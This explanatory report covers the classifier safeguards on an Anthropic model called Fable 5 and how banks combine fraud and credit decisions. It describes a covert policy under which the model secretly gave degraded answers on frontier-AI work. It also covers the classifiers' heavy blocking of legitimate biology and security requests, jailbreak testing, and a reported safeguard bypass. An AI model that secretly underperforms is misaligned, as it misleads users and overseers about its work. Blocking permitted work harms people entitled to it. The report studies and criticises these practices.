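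For hacking requests, the probe needs activations, which exist only once Fable 5 has begun to process the prompt. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, states that a flagged prompt never reached the model, which can't be quite right for these requests. A block can also come partway through an answer, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

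The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a block. They also keep checking throughout a long task. In one test of hacking ability, they flagged 407 of 410 sessions, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the opening request often didn't trigger them.

To train the cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then used automated attackers to produce more attacks and added these to the training data. It gave extra weight to long tasks that an AI agent carries out on its own, since these make large-scale abuse possible.

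The design follows Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Their "constitution" is a written set of rules about which content to block and which to allow. The developer prepares training examples that fit the rules, and the classifier learns to tell the two kinds of content apart. Anthropic's earlier Constitutional AI project also used written principles, but to train the assistant itself.

### When blocking is worth the cost

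Suppose a classifier estimates that a request is harmful with probability $p$. Let $C_{\text{harm}}$ be the cost of answering a harmful request and $C_{\text{block}}$ the cost of blocking a harmless one, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Answering then has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{harm}}$, and blocking has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{block}}$. Blocking is cheaper when

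$$p\,C_{\text{harm}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{block}}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{block}} + C_{\text{harm}}}$$

If answering a harmful request is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold for blocking is a 1% chance that the request is harmful. If it is 9,999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01%. A developer who fears a catastrophe therefore has reason to block requests that are almost certainly harmless.

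A fallback gives the user an answer from a less capable model instead of a refusal, so a wrongful block does less damage. If that cuts $C_{\text{block}}$ from 1 to 0.2 while $C_{\text{harm}}$ stays at 99, the threshold drops from 1% to 0.2%, and the developer should block more. But a fallback prevents less harm than a refusal, because the weaker model may give an attacker some help, so $C_{\text{harm}}$ should include only the *extra* harm that the stronger model makes possible. Switching has no benefit if the weaker model is just as useful to the attacker.

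The formula requires a true probability, and a classifier's raw score often isn't one. Suppose half the training examples were harmful and a request scores 99%. A request with that score is 99 times as likely to appear among harmful examples as among harmless ones. If only 1 request in 10,000 is harmful in real use, the probability that this one is harmful is about 1%.

As the background section showed, most flags can also be false when harmful requests are rare. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones is wrong in about 99 of every 100 flags. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 harmless requests.

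The threshold can still be right even if a large share of flags are false. In this example, the service blocks about 105 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. That is worthwhile if missing a harmful request does more than 105 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a harmless one. This tradeoff would be easy to defend for a filter against biological weapons but absurd for one against rude language.

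### The June launch

Anthropic released one model under two names on June 9, 2026. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners that defend important software. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, the company's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal with a stated reason unless they had set up the fallback.

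Anthropic said at the launch that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously so that it could release the model safely and quickly. On average, they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the rate can differ greatly between users. Suppose 4% of sessions concern biology or security and all of them fall back, while only 0.5% of the others do. The overall rate is then about 4.5%, although most users rarely notice the classifiers and a few trigger them every time. The real pattern was probably similar, since Vals AI, an independent testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions.

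Many of these blocks were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless, and says that this margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin lets fewer harmful requests through. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a technique that gets only slightly past the classifier will usually reach something harmless.

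For cybersecurity, Anthropic later published the four categories that its classifiers try to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
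| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

A penetration tester attacks a client's systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses. This work is legitimate, but the classifier is meant to block it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, so blocking the tester's request wouldn't count as a false positive. The company's false-positive figures therefore leave out some of the legitimate work that its classifiers block.

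There is less evidence about harmful requests that got through. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic doesn't expect to rule out such jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

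### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a hidden safeguard. When a user asked for help with building frontier language models, such as with training infrastructure, Fable 5 answered with deliberately reduced ability, without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the model's 319-page system card described the safeguard and that objections began within hours of the release.

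Nathan Lambert, who wrote a book on reinforcement learning from human feedback, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

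Anthropic restricted these requests because it didn't want to speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the least scrupulous companies would ignore them. This reasoning supports the restriction but doesn't explain why it had to be secret.

Secrecy has a security benefit, because a visible block tells an attacker that the attempt failed. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker learns when the classifiers have blocked it, then tries another approach. But honest researchers need the same information, because if they unknowingly get worse code, they may conclude that a good idea doesn't work. Users also can't report a mistake they can't see, so the developer loses a way to find false positives. And although 0.03% is only 300 requests in a million, nobody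 working on language models could be sure that theirs weren't among them.

By June 10, a day after the launch, Anthropic had apologized and said it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune. Flagged requests about frontier model development then went to Opus with a notice, as did those about hacking or biology. The spokesperson warned that users might get more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

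### A stricter classifier in July

On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had acted on a report of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do.

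Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. These false positives affected many more people than the restrictions on penetration testing did, because debugging is an everyday task for programmers.

If Anthropic was right about the reported behaviour, the stricter classifier prevented little harm that other models didn't already make possible, and the formula would give little reason to accept more false positives. But the company was also trying to get the model back into use, and a stricter classifier probably helped it reach an agreement with the government. A calculation made one request at a time leaves out that benefit.

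### New rules for biology in August

Biology had the broadest restrictions at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Legitimate research can closely resemble such work. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Researchers who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

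On August 7, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for feedback, and retrained the classifier on new data based on the revised rules.

Retraining a classifier on new rules can change its decisions. Suppose the old rules tell the classifier to block questions about how infections affect the body. The developer therefore labels a training example such as "My blood test shows a high white cell count. Could I have an infection?" as "block", and the classifier gives similar questions a harm score of 0.30. The new rules make an exception for people who want to understand their own test results. The developer changes the label to "allow" and adds similar examples, but keeps "block" for questions about altering a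 virus. After retraining, the blood-test question might score 0.001.

Raising the blocking threshold above 0.30 would also have allowed the blood-test question, along with every riskier request that scored below 0.30. Rewriting the rules changes the scores, so the classifier can allow more harmless requests without allowing more dangerous ones, but only if it learns to tell them apart well. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggered on harmful requests and dual-use research, so it may still miss some.

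If the 85% drop covers all biology fallbacks and the new classifier still catches everything it should, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks came from requests that Anthropic didn't need to block. But Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later applied the figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If that is what the figure measures, the drop across all biology fallbacks could be smaller.

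The update mostly helped students, clinicians and people with health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic defends the broad launch classifier by estimating that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, including for the many people who never ask about biology. It later made one check stricter in July and another more permissive in August without changing the main model, which also supports the case for a separate classifier. As Lambert pointed out, retraining a model to refuse less often can be much harder than adjusting a classifier.

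But the people who benefited from the early release were mostly not the ones affected by the errors. A programmer could use the new model in June, except during the suspension, while a patient who wanted help with a lab result had to wait until August and a drug designer even longer. The fallback made the delay less harmful because these users could still get answers from an Opus model, the best that Anthropic had offered the public before June.

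Some users also had to pay when the classifier wrongly blocked legitimate requests. According to the September version of the help page, Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before any answer appears, and charges separately for the Opus answer. The company charges for the blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks, and says that false positives are less common in biology than in cybersecurity, where such blocks are free.

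### How testers counted blocked questions

Opus 4.8 answered some of the questions put to Fable 5, so Fable 5's benchmark scores depended on how testers counted those answers. Vals AI published two results for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table adds Anthropic's result for Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the extra classifiers.

| System and scoring | Correct answers on GPQA Diamond |
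|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 94.1% |
| Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 answering blocked questions | 93.2% |
| Fable 5, with blocked questions counted as failures | 55.6% |

The last result put Fable 5 in 94th place, compared with second when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. The lower rank is a poor measure of what the model knows, but it shows what a developer gets without setting up the fallback. For everyone else, the classifiers made almost no difference on this test, because Opus 4.8 could also answer most of the blocked questions.

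Classifiers can lower scores more on harder tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests coding in command-line environments, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. The classifiers switched Fable 5 to Opus in 20.9% of attempts. If those attempts account for the whole gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the switch lowered their success rate by about 18 percentage points. The classifiers would then have removed about 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8, although the 3.7-point gap comes from a few hundred attempts and could partly be chance. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software engineering problems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differed by only 0.3 points.

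Testers couldn't always tell which model had answered. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded a switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over. The switched tasks may have been harder, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference.

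Other testers objected to Anthropic's data retention rule for Fable 5. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation wouldn't run its private reasoning tests under that condition.

Scoring rules can also distort comparisons between versions. In Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1, released on September 1, it scored 31.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, compared with 17.1% for Fable 5. According to a footnote, Fable 5 got zero on tasks where its safeguards intervened. For Fable 5.1, an Opus model completed such tasks, so some of the improvement may come from the scoring.

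In the same results, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes this gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic says only that switching to Opus probably lowered Fable 5.1's scores.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that testing with the classifiers and testing without them both have drawbacks. A score without them describes a model that the public can't use, and a score with them can become outdated whenever Anthropic adjusts them. Testers can address most of these problems by publishing results under both counting rules, along with the share of blocked tasks and the test date.

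### Later versions and vetted users

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocked them in compiled programs. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The type of code therefore gives the classifier some evidence of the user's purpose, although some people examine compiled programs for good reasons.

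Anthropic reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity as a result, and says elsewhere that Claude Code users can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different measures, because interventions include correct blocks. Some of the drop also comes from allowing a kind of request that the company used to block on purpose, so not all of it reflects a more accurate classifier.

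Because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than Fable 5, Anthropic also kept a wide safety margin. This fits the formula, since a missed harmful request can do more harm with a more capable model, which lowers the threshold. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers triggered less often than Fable 5's had at launch, but still more often than Opus 5's.

A fallback model needs good safeguards too. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the model that took over after a block. Opus, the fallback model, has its own classifiers and can also block the request, but an attacker who gets past them can still use a capable model.

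Fable 5.2, the current version, came out on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement as before, with one model released under two names. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 differs only in its more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Organizations that do beneficial work in these fields can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through two verification programs.

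Vetting helps because it changes the probability in the formula. Suppose a request about a virus has a 2% chance of being harmful when an anonymous user makes it, and the classifier should block anything above 1%. If vetted users are a hundred times less likely to mean harm, the same request from one of them has about a 0.02% chance of being harmful, and the classifier should allow it. Even a better classifier couldn't distinguish these two cases from the text alone, because the words are identical.

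The benefit depends on who can pass the vetting. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations, so a vaccine researcher elsewhere faced the same restrictions as an anonymous user. Anthropic has since expanded the programs.

OpenAI's stricter biology setting for GPT-6 Astra also depends on the user, but it makes the model more cautious with suspicious accounts rather than relaxing a classifier for vetted ones.

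## How banks combine fraud checks and credit decisions

Safeguards that treat vetted and suspicious users differently depend on estimating how likely a person is to mean harm. Banks have long estimated this for loan applicants, and they also have to judge whether an honest applicant will repay. They have usually given the two jobs to separate teams with separate models. Even if both models are accurate, the bank can approve loans that lose money and reject loans that would have been profitable.

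### From application to offer

Suppose someone applies online for a loan of 9,000 (all figures for this loan are invented). The lender first checks the applicant's identity. US banks must collect at least a name, date of birth, address and taxpayer number before opening an account, according to the Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019). A fraud model then looks for signs of deception, such as many applications from one device, and estimates the probability that the loan application is fraudulent.

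If the applicant passes the fraud checks, a credit model estimates the probability that an honest borrower will default, or stop repaying. It uses information such as income, existing debts and the applicant's record at a credit bureau, a company that collects payment histories. The lender checks separately whether the applicant can afford the repayments, because a borrower who skips meals to keep up with them costs the lender nothing. UK rules require lenders to consider both the risk to themselves and the risk to the borrower.

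Finally, the lender sets the amount and the interest rate. A higher rate can make up for a higher risk of default, but it does less to offset the risk of fraud, because a fraudster doesn't pay the interest.

*Improving a Credit Scoring Model by Incorporating Bank Statement Derived Features* (2016) notes that lenders work in stages, starting with the application form and often adding credit bureau checks, which avoids unnecessary costs and gives most applicants a quick decision. Experian's *Redefining risk management* (2024) states that lenders often make the credit decision before checking for fraud, so 30–50% of applications never get a fraud check. Experian sells software for both jobs, so its figures need independent confirmation.

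### Why fraud has its own team

A fraudster never intends to repay, while most people who default meant to repay and then lost a job or had some other setback. Both leave the bank with an unpaid loan, but the warning signs are different. Those of fraud may be visible on the day of the application, such as a mismatch between a name and a Social Security number. The risk of default depends more on the applicant's finances and on events that haven't happened yet.

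Fraud and credit teams also work on different timescales. *The Fraud Function*, an article in the Fraud Risk Practitioner's Handbook, describes fraud teams that have to decide within seconds or minutes, often with incomplete information. A credit team may wait months to learn whether a loan has gone bad. Fraudsters also change their tactics in response to the checks, so fraud models need frequent recalibration.

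When a real customer defaults, the bank can renegotiate the loan or sell the collateral, but if the customer's identity was invented, the bank's debt collectors have nobody to pursue.

Even among real borrowers, practitioners distinguish those who can't pay from those who won't. Bravo, Thomas and Weber (2017), in *Competing Risks in Credit Scoring*, tested whether this distinction improves credit models, using two sets of about 25,000 loans each to small and medium-sized businesses. An algorithm divided the defaulters into the two groups by what happened after the loan began, such as renegotiation and late payment. In the set where every loan had collateral, the "can't pay" group had renegotiated more than twice as often as the "won't pay" group, and its collateral was worth 3.6 times as much on average.

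The researchers then trained models to predict three outcomes (repayment and the two kinds of default) and reported better classification than with a single category for all defaulters. But their "won't pay" group doesn't measure fraud. They used an algorithm to infer unwillingness from behaviour, and a borrower who withholds payment in a dispute may have been honest when applying.

### Two cut-offs and one expected value

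In the invented example, the lender gains 600 if the borrower repays. An honest borrower who defaults costs it 5,000 on average, because it recovers part of the 9,000. A fraudster costs it the full 9,000. If $f$ is the probability of fraud and $d$ is the probability that an honest applicant defaults, the expected value of approving the loan is

$$V = (1-f)\big[(1-d)\,600 - d\cdot 5{,}000\big] - f\cdot 9{,}000$$

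The part in square brackets is the average result with an honest applicant. The rest of the formula allows for the chance that the applicant is a fraudster.

Suppose the fraud team rejects anyone with a fraud probability above 3%, and the credit team rejects anyone with a default probability above 8%. The results for two applicants are:

| Applicant | Fraud probability | Default probability | Decision with two cut-offs | Expected value |
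|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.5% | 7.5% | Approve | −50 |
| Ben | 3.5% | 1% | Reject | +210 |

Ana passes both checks, but lending to her loses money on average. The expected gain is 180 if she is honest, or 175.5 after allowing for the 2.5% chance that she isn't, while the expected fraud loss is 225. Ben fails the fraud check by half a point, even though his low risk of default more than makes up for the extra fraud risk.

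Each cut-off looks cautious on its own. The lender would break even at a default probability of 10.7% if there were no fraud, and at a fraud probability of 6.25% if there were no defaults. But the same gain of 600 has to cover losses from both, so the acceptable level of one risk depends on the other. The lender can accept a fraud probability of up to 5.7% when the default probability is 1%, but only 1.7% when it is 8%.

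If the lender kept the fraud limit at 3% and lowered the default limit to 5.7%, it would never approve a loan with a negative expected value, but it would also reject some loans with a positive one. For example, it would reject an applicant with a fraud probability of 0.5% and a default probability of 8%, whose loan has an expected value of about 106.

### Sharing data, a table or one decision

The easiest way to integrate fraud checks and credit decisions is to let the two teams see each other's data. The practitioner's handbook describes a customer who is refused credit, partly because of inconsistencies in the credit bureau's data, but still gets an ordinary bank account because the fraud team never learns of the refusal. The customer then uses the account to move stolen money, though neither team's decision was unreasonable given what it knew.

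A two-score decision table goes further. The bank keeps both models but sets a rule for each combination of their scores. The invented loan would have these expected values:

| Fraud probability | Default 1% | Default 4% | Default 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 496 | 329 | 162 |
| 2% | 353 | 188 | 24 |
| 3.5% | 210 | 48 | −114 |
| 5% | 67 | −93 | −252 |

A bank could approve the combinations with clearly positive values, reject the clearly negative ones and investigate those near zero. Staff can read and audit such a table easily, but everyone within a cell gets the same treatment, so some applicants near the edges will get the wrong decision.

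The most integrated form compares the expected value of each available action for each applicant, including actions other than approval and refusal. Suppose an extra identity check costs 20 and catches half of all fraudsters without turning away any honest applicants. With that check, Ana's loan has an expected value of about +43. The bank could also charge a higher price. Without the check, her loan would break even if the gain from full repayment rose from 600 to about 655, as long as the higher price didn't make her more likely to default.

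Banks can combine the two checks into one decision without merging the models, but statisticians have also built models that estimate fraud and default together. *The zero-inflated cure rate regression model* (2015) does this with loans from a Brazilian bank. It models how long each loan survives before the borrower stops paying. Some loans never fail, some fail after a time, and fraudulent ones have a survival time of zero. This lets the bank learn from fraud cases instead of leaving them out of its credit data. But the model would misclassify a fraudster who makes payments for a year to get a higher credit limit.

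Using a single calculation also makes the decision depend more on accurate probabilities. Ben's loan is worth 210 if his fraud probability is 3.5%, but at 6% it would lose about 29. Two faults in banks' data make such errors likely.

### Fraud that banks record as bad debt

Banks often put fraud losses in the wrong category when the borrower never existed. In synthetic identity fraud, a criminal invents a person, sometimes by combining a false name with a real Social Security number, often a child's. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) describes how the invented person acquires a credit history. The first application usually fails because the person has no credit record, but the lender's enquiry causes a credit bureau to create one. The criminal keeps applying until a lender approves an application, then makes small purchases and pays them off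 to raise the credit limit.

In the end, the criminal uses all the available credit and disappears. The amount stolen can exceed the credit limit. In one of the Federal Reserve's examples, a fraudster who owes $20,000 pays off the balance from a fake bank account. The lender makes the $20,000 available again before discovering that the payment has failed, and the fraudster leaves with $40,000.

This can look to the lender like a customer who ran out of money. Some lenders report it as a credit loss and others as fraud, and many don't think an investigation is worth the cost. The consulting firm Auriemma Group estimated that synthetic identities accounted for up to 20% of US lenders' credit losses in 2016, or $6 billion. ID Analytics, a fraud detection company, estimated that traditional fraud models failed to flag 85–95% of likely synthetic applicants. These are industry estimates, and definitions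 of this kind of fraud vary between firms.

Recording fraud as default is a form of label contamination, in which some training examples have the wrong label. Suppose a bank has made 10,000 of the loans in the example. It lent to 200 fraudsters, and 392 of the 9,800 honest borrowers (4%) defaulted, so the average loan was worth about 188. If the bank records half of the frauds as defaults, its measured fraud rate falls from 2% to 1% and its measured default rate rises from 4% to about 5%. The formula then gives an average value of about 228, because it counts 100 losses of 9,000 as losses of 5,000.

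The bank could correct that average by using the amounts it lost, but both models would still learn from the wrong labels. The fraud model would treat 100 fraudsters as honest, so it would be less likely to recognise the next ones. The credit model would associate their characteristics, such as a very short credit record at age 40, with an inability to pay. Immigrants and people who have recently left prison can have short records too, so the credit model may give honest applicants lower scores because they resemble fraudsters.

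Recording fraud as an ordinary bad debt also makes the crime easier to repeat. The credit bureaus delete the entry after seven years, and the criminal can then use the identity again. If the bank recognises the fraud, it can search for other accounts with the same address or Social Security number.

Contamination is especially dangerous for a single expected-value decision. In the example, the lender accepts more fraud risk from applicants who look unlikely to default. A criminal who has spent a year building an excellent credit record would benefit from this leniency. The calculation is only safe if the fraud model can recognise a credit record built to enable fraud, and it can't learn to do that from frauds labelled as ordinary defaults.

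Some bankers object to separating fraud losses from credit losses. In *Response to consultation on draft Regulatory Technical Standards on assessment methodologies*, sent to the European Banking Authority, one respondent argued that losses from fraud by a bank's own borrowers should count as credit losses. Accounting rules treat any shortfall on a loan as a credit impairment, whatever the cause, and it is hard to tell whether a borrower was dishonest from the start. The most a bank can lose on a loan is also usually known, which suits credit models better than the models banks use for rare disasters.

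These arguments are reasonable for accounts and capital, but they don't justify using a single label to train models. A bank can report one credit loss in its accounts and still note in its training data that the borrower was probably a fraudster. Consistent definitions would help. In 2021 the Federal Reserve announced a definition of synthetic identity fraud that an industry group had developed so that companies would classify cases the same way.

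### Applicants whose outcome the bank never sees

The other fault is selection bias. A bank only learns whether people repay if it lends to them, so it trains its credit model on applicants who passed the earlier checks. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, measured the effect at Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have rejected. Of these borrowers, 66% went at least three months without paying, compared with 39% of those it had approved in the usual way.

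The higher figure shows that Monedo's normal selection was useful. But a credit model trained only on the selected group will underestimate the risk of lending to everyone else. In a simulation, the researchers tested a credit model on previously approved applicants and estimated that 1.4% of the loans it would approve would go bad. When they tested it on new applicants of every kind, the rate was about 21%.

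A fraud check makes this harder to correct if it uses information that the credit model doesn't have. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of staff who reject applicants because of a court judgment, although the credit model would have approved them. The remaining applicants with similar credit data are then safer than one would predict from that data, and the model has no information that explains the difference. A fraud check that rejects applicants for using a suspicious device would have the same effect. Similarly, when a safety classifier blocks an answer, nobody can observe what the user would have done with it.

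This also weakens the case for approving Ben. His default probability of 1% comes from a credit model trained on people with fraud probabilities below 3%. If the bank replaces its two cut-offs with one calculation, it will start approving people from a group whose repayments it has never observed. Selection bias can also affect the fraud check. At lenders that make the credit decision first, the fraud team never examines applications that the credit team has rejected, so it may miss a criminal who is testing the system.

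Banks try to correct the bias with reject inference, which means estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved. The simplest version assumes they would all have defaulted. At Monedo this made the credit model much worse. Among the 20–40% of applicants the model rated safest, 31.4% turned out to be bad borrowers, compared with 23.9% when the researchers ignored rejected applicants.

Kozodoi and colleagues did better with a more selective method. They left out the rejected applicants who were most and least similar to approved ones, and used a simple model to predict outcomes for the rest. They added only the applicants with the most confident predictions to the training data, including more predicted bad borrowers than good ones. They then trained a stronger model on the expanded data and repeated the process until it brought no further improvement. The bad-loan rate fell modestly,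 to 22.1%.

In simulations, an older method that models approval and repayment together did better when staff had overridden more than about 20% of decisions for reasons missing from the credit model's data. The best way to correct for a fraud check may therefore depend on how many decisions the check changes.

Random approvals give the most reliable evidence, but they are expensive. Under the loan terms that Kozodoi and colleagues assumed for their profit estimates, a bank that loses half of each bad debt would lose an average of about $80 per $375 loan in a group where 66% of loans go bad. Randomly approving applicants suspected of fraud would be far riskier, and a bank can't skip a compulsory identity check to run an experiment. It could still approve a small random sample of people just above the fraud limit, such as Ben.

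### What lenders have measured

There is better evidence for using more data and for judging models by profit than for making one joint decision. The best study on data is *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2020), which examined the digital footprint people leave just by visiting a website or registering on it. Simple variables from this footprint predicted default about as well as credit bureau scores did. The two sources complemented each other, and using the footprint reduced default rates. The 2018 working paper by Berg and colleagues reports more than 250,000 observations.

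Fraud teams often already hold this kind of data, so the result suggests that credit teams would benefit from access to it. But the researchers tested whether the data predicts default, not whether a lender should merge its fraud and credit decisions. If some of the unpaid debts were really fraud, part of the benefit may have come from detecting that fraud.

Kozodoi and colleagues provide the evidence on profit. They calculated the expected profit on a loan as

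$$\pi = A(1+i)(1 - \mathrm{PD}\cdot\mathrm{LGD}) - A$$

Here $A$ is the amount lent, $i$ is the interest, PD is the probability of default, and LGD (loss given default) is the share of the debt that the lender loses in a default. They assumed an average loan of $375 and interest of 17.33%, based on US statistics. If the lender loses half of each bad debt, it breaks even at a default probability of almost 30%. A lender therefore needs to consider both the interest it charges and the share of the debt it would lose when setting a default cut-off.

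The researchers found that evaluating the credit model correctly helped more than retraining it. Their evaluation method uses an existing credit score to estimate how likely each rejected applicant is to default. It then repeatedly draws random outcomes from these estimates and averages the model's results over approved and rejected applicants together. At Monedo, this reduced the typical error in the predicted bad-loan rate from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points.

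A lender could use the better prediction to decide what share of applicants to approve. In the researchers' calculations, this raised profit by up to 5.7 cents per dollar lent, compared with up to 2.1 cents from retraining the model. They also give a gain of $29.27 per loan, but 5.7 cents per dollar on a $375 loan is only about $21, so the two figures don't agree. Both are estimates based on the model's accuracy and assumed loan terms, not profits that Monedo earned.

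There is little independent evidence on the full joint decision. The available evidence comes mostly from vendors and measures how common integration is and what managers think of it. FICO's *Predicting First-Party Fraud* describes credit risk and fraud as "two distinctly different departments" at most financial institutions. In Experian's survey of 750 managers, 51% said their organisations had centralised at least these two functions. Two-thirds believed they were turning away good customers for fear of fraud, and 57% named better risk management as a benefit of closer alignment. These answers do not show that fraud losses or wrongful refusals fell, and centralised departments can still use separate cut-offs for fraud and credit risk.

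Experian advises companies to record baseline results before they combine fraud and credit checks, because they will otherwise struggle to show an improvement. A stronger test would randomly assign applicants to the old cut-offs or the joint calculation, then compare profits, fraud losses and how many honest applicants were refused. It would have to run long enough to catch fraudsters who use synthetic identities and keep up their payments for the first year.

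### Why the law keeps some checks apart

Some checks must act as vetoes because the law doesn't let a bank trade them against profit. A bank can't skip an identity check just because the loan looks lucrative. A lender with a duty to assess affordability can't skip that assessment just because it expects to recover the money from the borrower's collateral. The expected-value formula counts only the lender's gains and losses, so the bank can use it only to choose among loans that have already passed these checks.

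Lenders' duty to explain refusals is another reason to keep the models separate. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, and under its implementing regulation, failing to reach a qualifying score isn't specific enough. With a separate credit model, the lender can cite a reason such as high debt relative to income. Under the joint calculation, the lender would refuse Ana because of two moderate risks, neither of which would be enough alone. It could work out which facts contributed most to her refusal, but the explanation would be harder to give and to check.

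Explaining a decision is even harder when the bank suspects fraud. Banks have to report suspicious activity to the government, and US law forbids them to tell the customer that they have filed a report. A criminal could also use a detailed explanation to pass the checks next time. If a bank combines fraud signals and credit data into one score, it has to separate them again before deciding what to tell the applicant.

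The same Act prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race and national origin. Data that helps detect fraud, such as the length of a credit record, may also single out recent immigrants. Separate models make it easier to check which information affects the credit decision. But the fraud check can still be unfair and turn these applicants away before the credit model evaluates them.

A European supervisory reporting template, *Reporting on Own Funds and Own Funds Requirements*, likewise lists external fraud as its own type of operational loss. In May 2026 the European Commission adopted a common taxonomy for such losses in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013*. Banks that must report external fraud losses separately have a reason to record them separately, which would also reduce label contamination.

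US guidance on models is more neutral. In April 2026 three banking agencies replaced the 2011 framework. According to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is not binding and is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It applies to statistical models in general but excludes generative AI.

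Parts of the guidance fit separate models well. It recommends starting with a clear statement of a model's purpose and warns that using the model for anything else adds risk. For example, a fraud score built to rank suspicious applications may not be accurate enough to use as a probability in the expected-value formula. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough influence to get changes made. This review may be easier when each model serves one purpose.

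But the guidance also asks banks to assess their models together, including how they interact and whether they rely on the same data or assumptions. Two accurate models with badly matched cut-offs would fail that assessment. Banks could still overlook the cut-offs, because the definition of a model excludes simple rule-based processes. A bank that validates its fraud and credit models separately should therefore also test the rule that combines them, using cases like Ana's and Ben's.

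## One joint decision or several layers

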